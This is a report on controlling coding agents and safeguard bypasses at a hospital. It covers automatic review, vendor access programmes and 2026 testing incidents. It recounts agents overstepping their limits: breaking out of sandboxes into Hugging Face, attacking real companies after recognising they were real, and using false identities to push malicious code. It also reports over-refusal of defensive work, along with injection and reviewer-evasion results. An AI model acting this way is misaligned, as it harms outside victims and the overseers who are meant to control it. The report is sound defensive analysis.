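Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands. However, the testers were working in a test environment and had less at stake than a developer working on a hospital's systems. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Its classifier did less well in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

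Too many prompts also lead people to weaken their settings. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of its command-line version had written rules allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and many of these rules would permit almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with no approvals or sandbox.

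### Replacing prompts with automatic review

One answer to fatigue is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and review only the actions that would reach outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Instead, a separate reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer method, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The proportions depend on the work and the sandbox settings, but users would find it much easier to take three prompts seriously than 720.

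OpenAI's reviewer considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect of the command. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so an explanation can't get a dangerous command approved. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one re-examines them. The slower check cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it also let more dangerous ones through. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

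Neither company presents automatic review as a guarantee. OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The reviewer also checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would miss damage an agent did to project files it was allowed to edit. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

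Even so, OpenAI now prefers automatic review to full access for customers of Daybreak, a programme that gives approved security professionals models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026) says the company is "strongly encouraging" those who use Codex to make the switch, through the app's defaults and interface. The announcement came a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems during a test. It doesn't ban full access or extend the change to other Codex users.

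OpenAI's requirements for its own staff are stricter. *Running Codex safely* shows that they permit only the two sandboxed modes. Larkmoor could adopt the same requirements, but it would also have to exclude the "never" approval policy. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that there is nothing to review under "never".

Some outside evidence supports the switch. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 attacks ten times, placing hostile instructions in material the agent read. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned the test, and OpenAI had released a newer version of the reviewer by the time the results appeared. The test shows little about the benefit of Claude Code's auto mode, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, compared with none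 in auto mode.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, and in October Anthropic said it would email their administrators before changing the default. Larkmoor should set its own default in the managed settings, so that a vendor's decision doesn't change how its agents work without a review. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so at Larkmoor a developer would have to approve any command that releases new system instructions or accesses the patient database. The sandbox and automatic review would handle routine work.

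## Deciding on, limiting and granting a bypass

Settings locked this firmly will sometimes block work that Larkmoor needs. Suppose someone publishes a flaw in the software behind its patient portal, and two of the hospital's security engineers want to know whether an intruder could use it to read appointments. They ask a coding agent to write a demonstration attack and run it on a test copy of the portal. The agent refuses, because a criminal would send much the same request.

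The wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from someone planning to repair the code or to attack it. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models in August. Refusals can also hinder the response to an emergency. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's responders could not use the most advanced models while they dealt with the attack, according to Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

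Larkmoor's pharmacologists have a similar problem when they ask about toxins. In each case a bypass can let the work go ahead, but it should weaken only the layer blocking the work.

### Finding the layer that refused

The engineers should therefore first find out what stopped them. In August 2026 OpenAI told its customers to distinguish between two kinds of refusal. If a filter outside the model has acted, the user may see a safety message, the service may switch to a different model, or the API may return a `cyber_policy` error. If the refusal comes from the model's training, the model replies that it won't help. At Larkmoor the cause could also be the hospital's own gateway or a permission rule on the laptop, both of which the security team can change without asking OpenAI.

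OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to two requests at different levels of access. The first request was for working attack code for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5's filters flagged the conversation, or the model refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the attack code and a vulnerable server to test it on. The second request was to run the attack against a live web address. GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive, wrote an attack tool and broke into a test service.

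Larkmoor's engineers have only a test copy to attack, so the middle level might be enough for them. Someone still has to check authorisation separately, because a web address in a prompt doesn't prove that the person typing it owns the site.

### Forms of bypass

The table lists five ways to loosen a deployed system's protections, with an example of each at Larkmoor.

| Form | What changes | What stays in place | Example |
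|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | The filter blocks only more severe content | Blocking of the worst content | A ward pharmacist reviews a month of overdose cases |
| Flag without blocking | The filter scores text but stops nothing | The scores, if someone reads them | The security team measures wrongful blocks for a week |
| Exemption from one classifier | One subject goes unscreened | Other classifiers and trained refusals | A pharmacologist studies a toxin |
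| More permissive model | The model itself refuses less | Outside filters, tool limits and monitoring | An engineer tests defences that the standard model won't attack |
| Emergency override | A looser configuration applies for a few minutes | Logging and an immediate alert | A doctor treats an overdose at night |

The poisons unit's looser self-harm threshold doesn't appear in the table because version 15 made it part of that unit's baseline. If a group will always need a different setting, Larkmoor should test and approve that setting as a baseline. Otherwise the group will have to renew the same bypass every month, and the approver will soon sign it without reading it.

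If a filter flags harmful answers without blocking them, they reach the user just as they would with no filter. The filter can still seem to be working, because its scores appear in the logs. Flagging without blocking is a good way to measure a filter on real traffic for a short time, but in the long term it protects the hospital only if someone acts on the flags.

An exemption from a single classifier is usually narrower than a more permissive model, because the exemption does not change the weights. If the weights change, Larkmoor has to treat the result as a new model and repeat its tests.

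### What a grant states

A grant should be precise enough for the gateway to enforce and for someone without background knowledge to understand. This grant covers the portal test and assumes that OpenAI has already approved Larkmoor for its security programme, Daybreak.

| Item | Grant for the portal test |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether the published flaw works on the test copy of the patient portal |
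| People | Two named engineers |
| Model | GPT-6 Sol |
| Project | A separate API project that no other application uses |
| Layer | OpenAI's cyber filters only; Larkmoor's filters, tool limits and logs stay on |
| End date | 18 December at 18:00, or the end of the test if that comes sooner |
| Compensating measures | No network route to live systems or patient data; a colleague from another team reads the sessions each day |
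| Revocation | The head of security or the engineer on call can turn off the access and cancel the project's key at any time |
| Approval | Someone other than the two engineers and their manager |

The entry for the layer being bypassed is easy to write too broadly. If it said "safeguards off", an engineer might reasonably disable the logs too, which would make a mistake much harder to notice. Anthropic had a similar problem on its contractor platforms, where one flag turned off both blocking and logging.

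Naming the project in the grant also stops the engineers from using the bypass in their other work, and naming the engineers stops anyone else who obtains the project's key from using it.

The end date should take effect automatically. Larkmoor's gateway can store the expiry time and refuse the project's requests after that. An extension should need a new approval with a reason. The grant then goes into an exception record, so an auditor can match a loose setting to the decision that allowed it.

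### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began its programme for security professionals in February 2026 under the name Trusted Access for Cyber. In August it introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models with fewer refusals for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity. A help page that OpenAI was still updating at the end of November shows how the tiers apply to each model. Without Daybreak, every general model runs with standard safeguards and the cyber models aren't available.

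| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

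One approval can therefore widen the access granted by another. Suppose 30 people at Larkmoor have Blue, and the hospital later obtains Red for two researchers in the same workspace. The 30 can now get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra, although nobody has reviewed their access again. Larkmoor's approver should consider every Blue user before accepting Red, or ask OpenAI whether the researchers can have a separate workspace.

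Daybreak is off by default, even after OpenAI's approval. For the API, an owner of the customer's organisation has to enable it for a particular project, which cannot be the default one. For ChatGPT and Codex, a workspace owner enables it for chosen people or groups. The user then turns it on for a request, with a switch in the Codex app or a setting called `access_programs.cyber` in an API call. If the user doesn't turn it on, the standard safeguards apply.

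This is a sensible design because the protection stays in place if someone forgets a step. However, OpenAI says older models keep their previous behaviour in software that has no switch. Larkmoor should send a request that the standard safeguards ought to block, and check the result with Daybreak both on and off.

It should repeat the test when the grant ends. In August OpenAI told administrators to create a new API key, or refresh the project's credentials, after changing a Daybreak setting and before testing it. An old key might therefore keep its old permissions for a while after an administrator turns Daybreak off, unless the administrator also cancels the key.

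Customers may use Daybreak only for internal work on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Larkmoor couldn't use it to run a chatbot for patients or lend it to an outside testing firm. OpenAI runs a separate partner programme for companies that want to build its cyber models into their products. The help page also doesn't mention an expiry date for approvals, which is another reason for Larkmoor to set its own.

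Access to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, has further conditions. OpenAI rates the model's cyber capabilities as Critical, the highest level in its safety framework, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. A customer with Red still needs OpenAI's approval for this model, and OpenAI must verify the customer's security arrangements. API requests must come from network addresses on an approved list, so someone who stole a customer's key would also need access to the customer's network. OpenAI has also added monitoring that checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is allowed to do.

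A model with fewer refusals can also do harm that its user never asked for. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the new model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. According to IBTimes Australia, OpenAI also tested it without the safety instructions used in deployment. The model overstepped its limits in 0.07% of the graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. These figures are OpenAI's own, and runs at a hospital might go differently. Still, they suggest that a grant of access to "a cyber model" omits important information if it doesn't name the model.

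### What OpenAI's completion test measures

In August, OpenAI published a test of how often its models respond to requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting past a login or chaining several flaws. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards on, completed 1.5%.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
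| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI said in the same announcement that Blue removes the filters around Sol, although according to its help pages some can still apply. Removing them raised completion by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the remaining refusals must have come from Sol's training. In one example, a user asked for a tool to get past the password store on Apple's computers and decrypt cookies saved by Chrome. Sol refused with and without the filters, but GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to help.

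OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. The test measures willingness to answer, not whether the answers worked or whether the people who send such requests in practice have permission. All the requests were for advanced attack techniques, so the 2.0% doesn't mean that Blue is useless for reviewing code or investigating a break-in, the uses OpenAI recommends it for.

A model that refuses fewer requests is also not necessarily more skilled. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than ordinary Sol at finding flaws and writing reports on them, which OpenAI thinks is because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Sol with Blue did best on a hard test of building attacks, under the standard limit of 300 steps. These results contradict Infosecurity Magazine's report that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed OpenAI's other models on every task. For the portal test, Larkmoor's engineers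 might therefore get better work from the model that refuses more, provided it doesn't refuse their request.

### Anthropic's exemptions

Anthropic's best-documented bypass applies to its classifiers for biological weapons and similar dangers. Anthropic can exempt a vetted organisation from only the classifier that obstructs its work, and it continues to monitor the organisation's use. A vaccine laboratory might need an exemption to discuss how a virus spreads, but it would not need one from the chemical weapons classifier.

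Under the version of its safety policy that applied in 2025, Anthropic had to show that other controls provided an equivalent level of assurance before it gave trusted users a model with reduced safeguards. It could combine vetting with secure access, monitoring, stored logs and an incident response plan. An applicant's reputation alone would not meet this condition, because an employee of a reputable laboratory can misuse an account or lose the password.

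Anthropic's Glasswing programme gives vetted users access to cybersecurity capabilities that its public models might block, according to IBTimes Australia. Access to its most capable models has also depended on governments. In the summer of 2026, the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a group of US organisations got Mythos 5 back first, under a separate government approval. A hospital that depended on one of these models for security testing would have had to stop that testing, even if its own bypass grants allowed it.

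Monitoring is a natural compensating measure for an exempt user, but it conflicts with medical privacy. Many hospitals want zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or replies. The provider can then screen each request as it arrives but can't look for an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a partial solution that Anthropic released as a public test in November. The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and Anthropic's automated systems search them for suspicious patterns. When they find one, they create a report that contains no prompts or replies, and the customer's security team investigates.

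No one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations, so the investigation depends entirely on the customer. At Larkmoor, the security engineers who hold the bypass might also receive the reports, so the hospital should send the reports to somebody else, perhaps its internal auditors. The service didn't yet support Microsoft Foundry at launch, so Larkmoor couldn't rely on the service if it used Claude there.

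### Microsoft's modified filters

Microsoft's arrangement for OpenAI's models on Azure gives the customer more discretion. A managed customer that gets approval for modified content filters can turn off the four harm filters, or set them to report the severity of content without blocking it. The customer then decides which of its deployments use the modified filters. The arrangement doesn't limit the change to a particular project or month, so Larkmoor would have to add those limits itself.

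Microsoft also runs abuse monitoring, which looks for patterns of misuse and may store prompts for human review. Customers with sensitive data can apply separately to change this. Each application may be reasonable on its own, but a hospital granted both would remove the filter and the provider's chance of noticing what came through, leaving only the hospital's own monitoring.

| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic's exemptions | Microsoft's modified filters |
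|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Approved individuals for Blue; approved organisations for both tiers | Vetted organisations | Approved managed customers |
| What it loosens | Refusals on cybersecurity | Chosen classifiers | Any or all of the main content filters |
| Who turns it on | The customer's administrator, then the user for each request | Anthropic | The customer, for each deployment |
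| Main protection that remains | Monitoring, rules on use and some refusals | Monitoring and the other classifiers | The model's trained refusals and any abuse monitoring |

Larkmoor could copy Daybreak's switches for bypasses on its own servers. Its gateway would apply the looser setting only if an administrator had enabled it for the project and the user asked for it in that request. Most of an engineer's requests during the portal test won't need the bypass, so they would keep the normal protections.

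### What a bypass costs

A small calculation helps to show how much protection a bypass removes. Let *m* be the share of harmful requests that the filter normally misses. Let *h* be the share of all harmful requests that fall under the bypass, and *c* the share of those that the compensating measures catch. The filter still covers the remaining 1 − *h*, so the total share missed is

(1 − *h*)*m* + *h*(1 − *c*).

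Suppose the filter misses 5% of harmful requests and a fifth of harmful requests fall under the bypass. With no compensating measures, the system misses 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24%, nearly five times as many as without the bypass. If compensating measures catch 70% of the harmful requests under the bypass, the total falls to 4% + 6% = 10%. The table keeps *m* at 5% and varies the other two.

| Share of harmful requests under the bypass | Nothing catches them | Measures catch 70% | Measures catch 95% |
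|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 17.5% | 5.0% |

The last column stays at 5% because the compensating measures there are as good as the filter they replace. The total returns to *m* only when *c* equals 1 − *m*, however many harmful requests the bypass covers. A requirement for equivalent assurance can be read as requiring this value of *c*. If a filter catches 95% of harmful requests, a daily review that catches 70% isn't equivalent, although it may be good enough for a small, well-chosen group.

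Careful vetting lowers *h* instead. If only 1% of harmful requests come from the exempt group, the total rises from 5% to about 6%, even without compensating measures. This is the best argument for limiting a bypass to a few named people.

*h* is also the hardest number to know, and it can change suddenly. If an attacker who sends a fifth of all harmful requests stole an exempt user's login and moved everything to that account, the bypass would cover 20% of harmful requests instead of the 1% the approver estimated. The approver's calculation should therefore account for hardware security keys and lists of approved networks as much as for vetting. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak users since September.

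The value of *c* can also be misleading, because it includes harmful requests that a reviewer catches only when reading the sessions the next morning, after the model has answered. Suppose half of the 70% caught in the example were caught only afterwards. The reviewers could still close an account or warn a victim, but 17% of harmful requests would have received an answer. Larkmoor should estimate separately the share caught before the model answers and the share caught after.

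The calculation also leaves out the benefit of a bypass. The large service used earlier to compare thresholds receives 100 harmful requests a day. Its strict setting missed five of them and wrongly blocked about 5,000 legitimate requests, half of them from toxicologists and pharmacists. Exempting those specialists would let through 2,500 more legitimate requests a day. If 20 of the harmful requests came through their accounts, the service would miss 19 more than before without compensating measures, or one for about every 130 legitimate requests freed. With measures that caught 70% of those 20, it would miss five more, or one for every 500 freed. Whether either rate is acceptable depends on the harm, and the operators of a medicines help desk might accept one that the operators of a weapons filter never should.

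### Time limits in industrial safety systems

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with bypasses for decades. The international standard IEC 61511 covers their automatic safety systems, such as a sensor and valve that cut off the supply to a tank when the pressure gets too high. Technicians sometimes have to bypass such a system to test or repair it while the plant keeps running. The standard requires authorisation, a time limit and compensating measures, such as having a worker watch a separate pressure gauge and close the valve by hand if necessary.

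The same formula shows why the time limit matters there. Suppose the system fails to act on one in 100 dangerous rises in pressure, and technicians bypass it for 88 hours a year, or 1% of the time. With no compensating measures, the plant misses 0.99 × 1% + 1%, or about 2%, of dangerous rises, so a few days of bypass roughly double the share missed over the year. If the worker at the gauge catches nine in ten of the rises that occur during a bypass, the plant misses about 1.1%.

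Here *h* is the share of time for which the bypass is active. Switching off the valve doesn't make the pressure in the tank rise, so a shorter bypass means proportionately less danger. Attackers, however, can wait for a bypass or look for one, and a week may be all they need, so Larkmoor can't claim that halving the duration halves the risk. A time limit still helps the hospital, because a login stolen in January can't be used to exploit a bypass that ended in December.

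The plant also returns to its earlier level of safety when the repair is finished. But if a model has given someone a working attack on hospital software, that person still has it after the bypass ends. Larkmoor can limit this risk by narrowing what the bypass lets people ask. For the portal test, it can also keep the agent away from live systems, so that a mistake damages only a copy.

Another difference is that a plant bypass usually ends with a repair, whereas a security team's need for attack code is ongoing. A strict three-week limit might suit the portal test, but it would only annoy a group that runs such tests all year. For that group, Larkmoor could end the access each quarter unless the approver has reviewed how people used it and who still needs it.

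### Emergency overrides

All of these grants work only when there is time to ask for them. At three in the morning, a doctor in a Larkmoor emergency department may need to know whether a second drug has made an overdose more dangerous, and the filter may block her question. NIST's SP 800-53 has an optional control for such situations, AC-3(10), called audited override of access control mechanisms. The organisation decides in advance which roles may override an automatic access decision and under what conditions, and it records each use. NIST gives a threat to human life as one example of a suitable condition.

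Hospitals often allow a similar bypass for patient records. A doctor who normally can't open a file may do so in an emergency by giving a reason, and someone reviews the access afterwards. Because this review replaces prior approval, it has to happen every time.

AC-3(10) was written for access decisions, which each concern a known file. The effects of a filter override are harder to predict because the doctor's next question could be about anything. Larkmoor can reduce this uncertainty by making the override switch to a configuration it has already tested. Version 15, which has the poisons unit's looser self-harm threshold, is the obvious choice. When the doctor presses a button and picks a reason, the gateway applies version 15 to her session for 20 minutes and immediately alerts the engineer on call. The override gives her no new access to patient records and leaves logging on.

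Some staff will misuse the override, and those who find the filter tiresome may start pressing it out of habit. The reviews should reveal both. Suppose doctors use the override 60 times in a month, 54 of them for ordinary questions about paracetamol. Reprimanding the doctors would achieve little, because the baseline for emergency departments is too strict. Larkmoor should propose and test a new threshold so that overrides can become rare again.

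The button works only for layers that Larkmoor controls. It can't switch off a provider's classifier or change a trained refusal, and a provider may take days to approve an exemption. In August OpenAI didn't let people it had turned down for Daybreak retry or appeal, and its support staff couldn't change the result. It also removed some individual users' access to Blue after correcting a verification error. They could reapply, but OpenAI didn't promise to restore their access.

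A hospital that waits until intruders are in its network will therefore apply for access too late. Larkmoor should obtain any access its security team would need in an attack beforehand, test it twice a year and keep it switched off between tests. It also needs a fallback in case that access becomes unavailable, such as an open model on an isolated server, already tested for the work.

### Who gets approved

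One objection to vetting is that it favours large customers. Companies with a legal department and a sales contact can answer a provider's questions, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have neither. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that this leaves independent maintainers exposed to automated tools that find flaws in their code, although the companies with access depend on that code. The blog post gives no data, but the providers' rules support part of its argument. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, though a few have access as an exception. Microsoft also shut out new customers by limiting full control of its filters to existing managed customers.

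OpenAI has acknowledged that its filters block legitimate defensive work and that researchers met persistent refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber. When the US government restricted Fable 5, around 100 security researchers signed an open letter saying that the ban took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers also object to the limits on Blue, saying that attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, while defenders who follow the rules cannot get comparable help.

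OpenAI answers first that the requests are ambiguous. If the provider can't tell from the text whether someone is attacking or defending, it has to rely on evidence about the person, and an established organisation can supply more of it. OpenAI also says that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access, and that it expects to widen access as its checks on identity and authorisation improve. Individuals can already apply for Blue.

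OpenAI has also tried to help smaller defenders in other ways. In June it described Patch the Planet, a project that helps maintainers of open-source software fix reported flaws. More than 30 projects had agreed to take part, including the programming languages Go and Python. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI now offers $1 billion in credits for defenders. IBTimes Australia describes the programme as a subsidy for government agencies and providers of essential services with limited resources. As a hospital group, Larkmoor might well qualify, but credits don't help a researcher who isn't eligible for the tier she needs.

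How much vetting can achieve depends partly on how far freely available models lag behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI has no commercial stake in this dispute.

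A few months' head start is useful if the people who can repair important software get access during that time. This supports withholding the strongest models from the public for a while, but it also makes excluding independent maintainers more harmful, since attackers may have similar tools before the maintainers do. The objection to restricted access is therefore strongest for people who maintain widely used code. OpenAI's partner schemes reach some of them. OpenAI says thousands of professionals take part in Daybreak, but outsiders can't tell how many applicants it has wrongly turned away without knowing how many applied and why some were refused.

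Larkmoor's own approvals could become unfair in the same way. A senior toxicologist who knows the head of security may get a bypass in an afternoon, while a junior pharmacist on night shifts applies and gets no reply. The hospital can reduce this by setting a deadline for decisions, giving a reason for each refusal and letting a second person hear appeals. It should also compare approval rates between departments, because staff who never apply may already have found a way around the filter.

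## Running tests with safeguards switched off

In the portal test, an agent will work on attack code while OpenAI's cyber filters are loosened. The agent will run commands as well as write text, so a mistake could affect a real system. Developers and government institutes routinely run similar tests. In the summer of 2026, three of them reported that agents had acted against real people or organisations during testing.

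### Why testers remove the filters

Testing a model with its filters on mainly measures the filters. Suppose one model can complete 2% of a set of attack tasks and another can complete 60%, and a filter blocks 98% of attempts by either. In 100 attempts each, the weaker model would almost certainly complete no tasks, and the stronger model would complete about one on average. The stronger model would also have a 30% chance of completing none, which would make the two look equally harmless. The difference would show only after someone found a jailbreak, stole the weights or obtained an exemption.

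Developers need test results without filters to decide how strong the filters must be and who may use the model. Testers also try to bring out a model's full ability in other ways. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety training. AISI has found that agents' measured ability changes when testers raise the limit on computing power.

Once the filters are off, the test environment has to stop nearly everything that they would have stopped. Testers can still keep a monitor that alerts a person without blocking the agent, since it leaves the test score unchanged. A monitor that looks for actions outside the agreed targets would be more useful than an ordinary misuse classifier, which would flag almost every run because the task is itself an attack.

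### Three incidents in 2026

The table compares the accounts in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published in August. All three organisations had deliberately removed safeguards. AISI had also deliberately opened the internet connection, while Anthropic's test machines were connected by mistake and OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment.

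| | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard off | Developers' cyber classifiers | Misuse classifiers and the usual monitoring | Production cyber classifiers |
| Boundary assumed to hold | Agents would use the internet only for the task | Test machines had no internet access | Agents could reach only approved internal services |
| What failed | Agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs | The machines were online, and Claude broke into three organisations | Agents broke through an internal service and then into Hugging Face |
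| How staff noticed | A general network alert | A review of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | A security alert, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| What changed | Tighter network controls, live monitoring, redesigned tests | More transcript monitoring, stricter checks on vendors | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, faster shutdown |

Each organisation was describing its own failure, so outside checks matter. OpenAI worked with METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, on a separate assessment. AISI and Anthropic said they were arranging reviews with METR.

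### A connection left open on purpose

AISI asked agents to break into a simulated network and gave them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI counted 19 actions outside the test, in ten of the 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance had prevented it.

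By these counts, Mythos 5 went outside the test in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That is not a reliable estimate of how often the model behaves this way, because the runs influenced one another. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. AISI also says a misconfigured prompt sometimes implied that the agent could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also went outside the test in some correctly configured runs.

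The institute already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged an open connection acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough. Larkmoor's approval for the portal test should therefore lapse if the engineers switch to a newer model, even if nothing else changes.

The activity began on 25 July, but the alert came on 28 July. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had made the three changes in the table and could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

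### Isolation that nobody had checked

Anthropic's test environment belonged to an outside firm, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected to the internet. Claude's prompts ruled out internet access, so it mostly treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

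The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real and continued. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped, but it had already broken in, and the evidence is a single run. Anthropic sees the model's stopping as a hopeful sign but says it would need more tests to be confident.

Six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, so occasional spot checks would probably have missed the problem. Checking the machines' internet access before the tests could have revealed the problem immediately. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

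Anthropic corrected its account on 3 August, changing only the name of the test in OpenAI's incident. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, adds that the breaches led to a temporary halt in AI training.

*AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, reports that OpenAI had a similar failure in a test with Irregular. OpenAI's model also attacked a real website whose address matched a fictional name. Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes three different fictional scenarios, though all three may have shared the same faulty network setup.

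The commentary recommends that customers ask whether a tester could find out, months later, which runs used a faulty configuration. If Larkmoor hires an outside firm to test its portal, the contract should require the firm to keep a record of every run's configuration and to report any fault it discovers later.

### Isolation that the agents broke

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service. They found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for solutions to their test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private source code repositories.

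An internal research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI offers Sol to Daybreak customers, so Larkmoor can't assume that only internal models behave like this.

Several warnings had come earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through the package service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call connected the scanning with the test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They rebuilt the service and blocked the flaws they knew about, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July,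 agents reached the internet again.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test when nobody responds. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But in June an alert reached people and they let the test continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the extra monitoring.

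The tasks' difficulty also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and its creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so agents were more than 40 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to probe their surroundings the longer OpenAI let them work.

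### Realistic tests and isolated tests

The main reason to give an agent internet access is that real attackers have it. An agent that can't download a tool or look up a software flaw may fail at an attack it could carry out with access. A developer relying on that result might release the model with filters that are too weak.

Some of that realism is possible without a live connection. AISI used simulations, which involved no real software maintainers, to measure how often models attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks. These attacks target software that other programs depend on. AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra had attempted them more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

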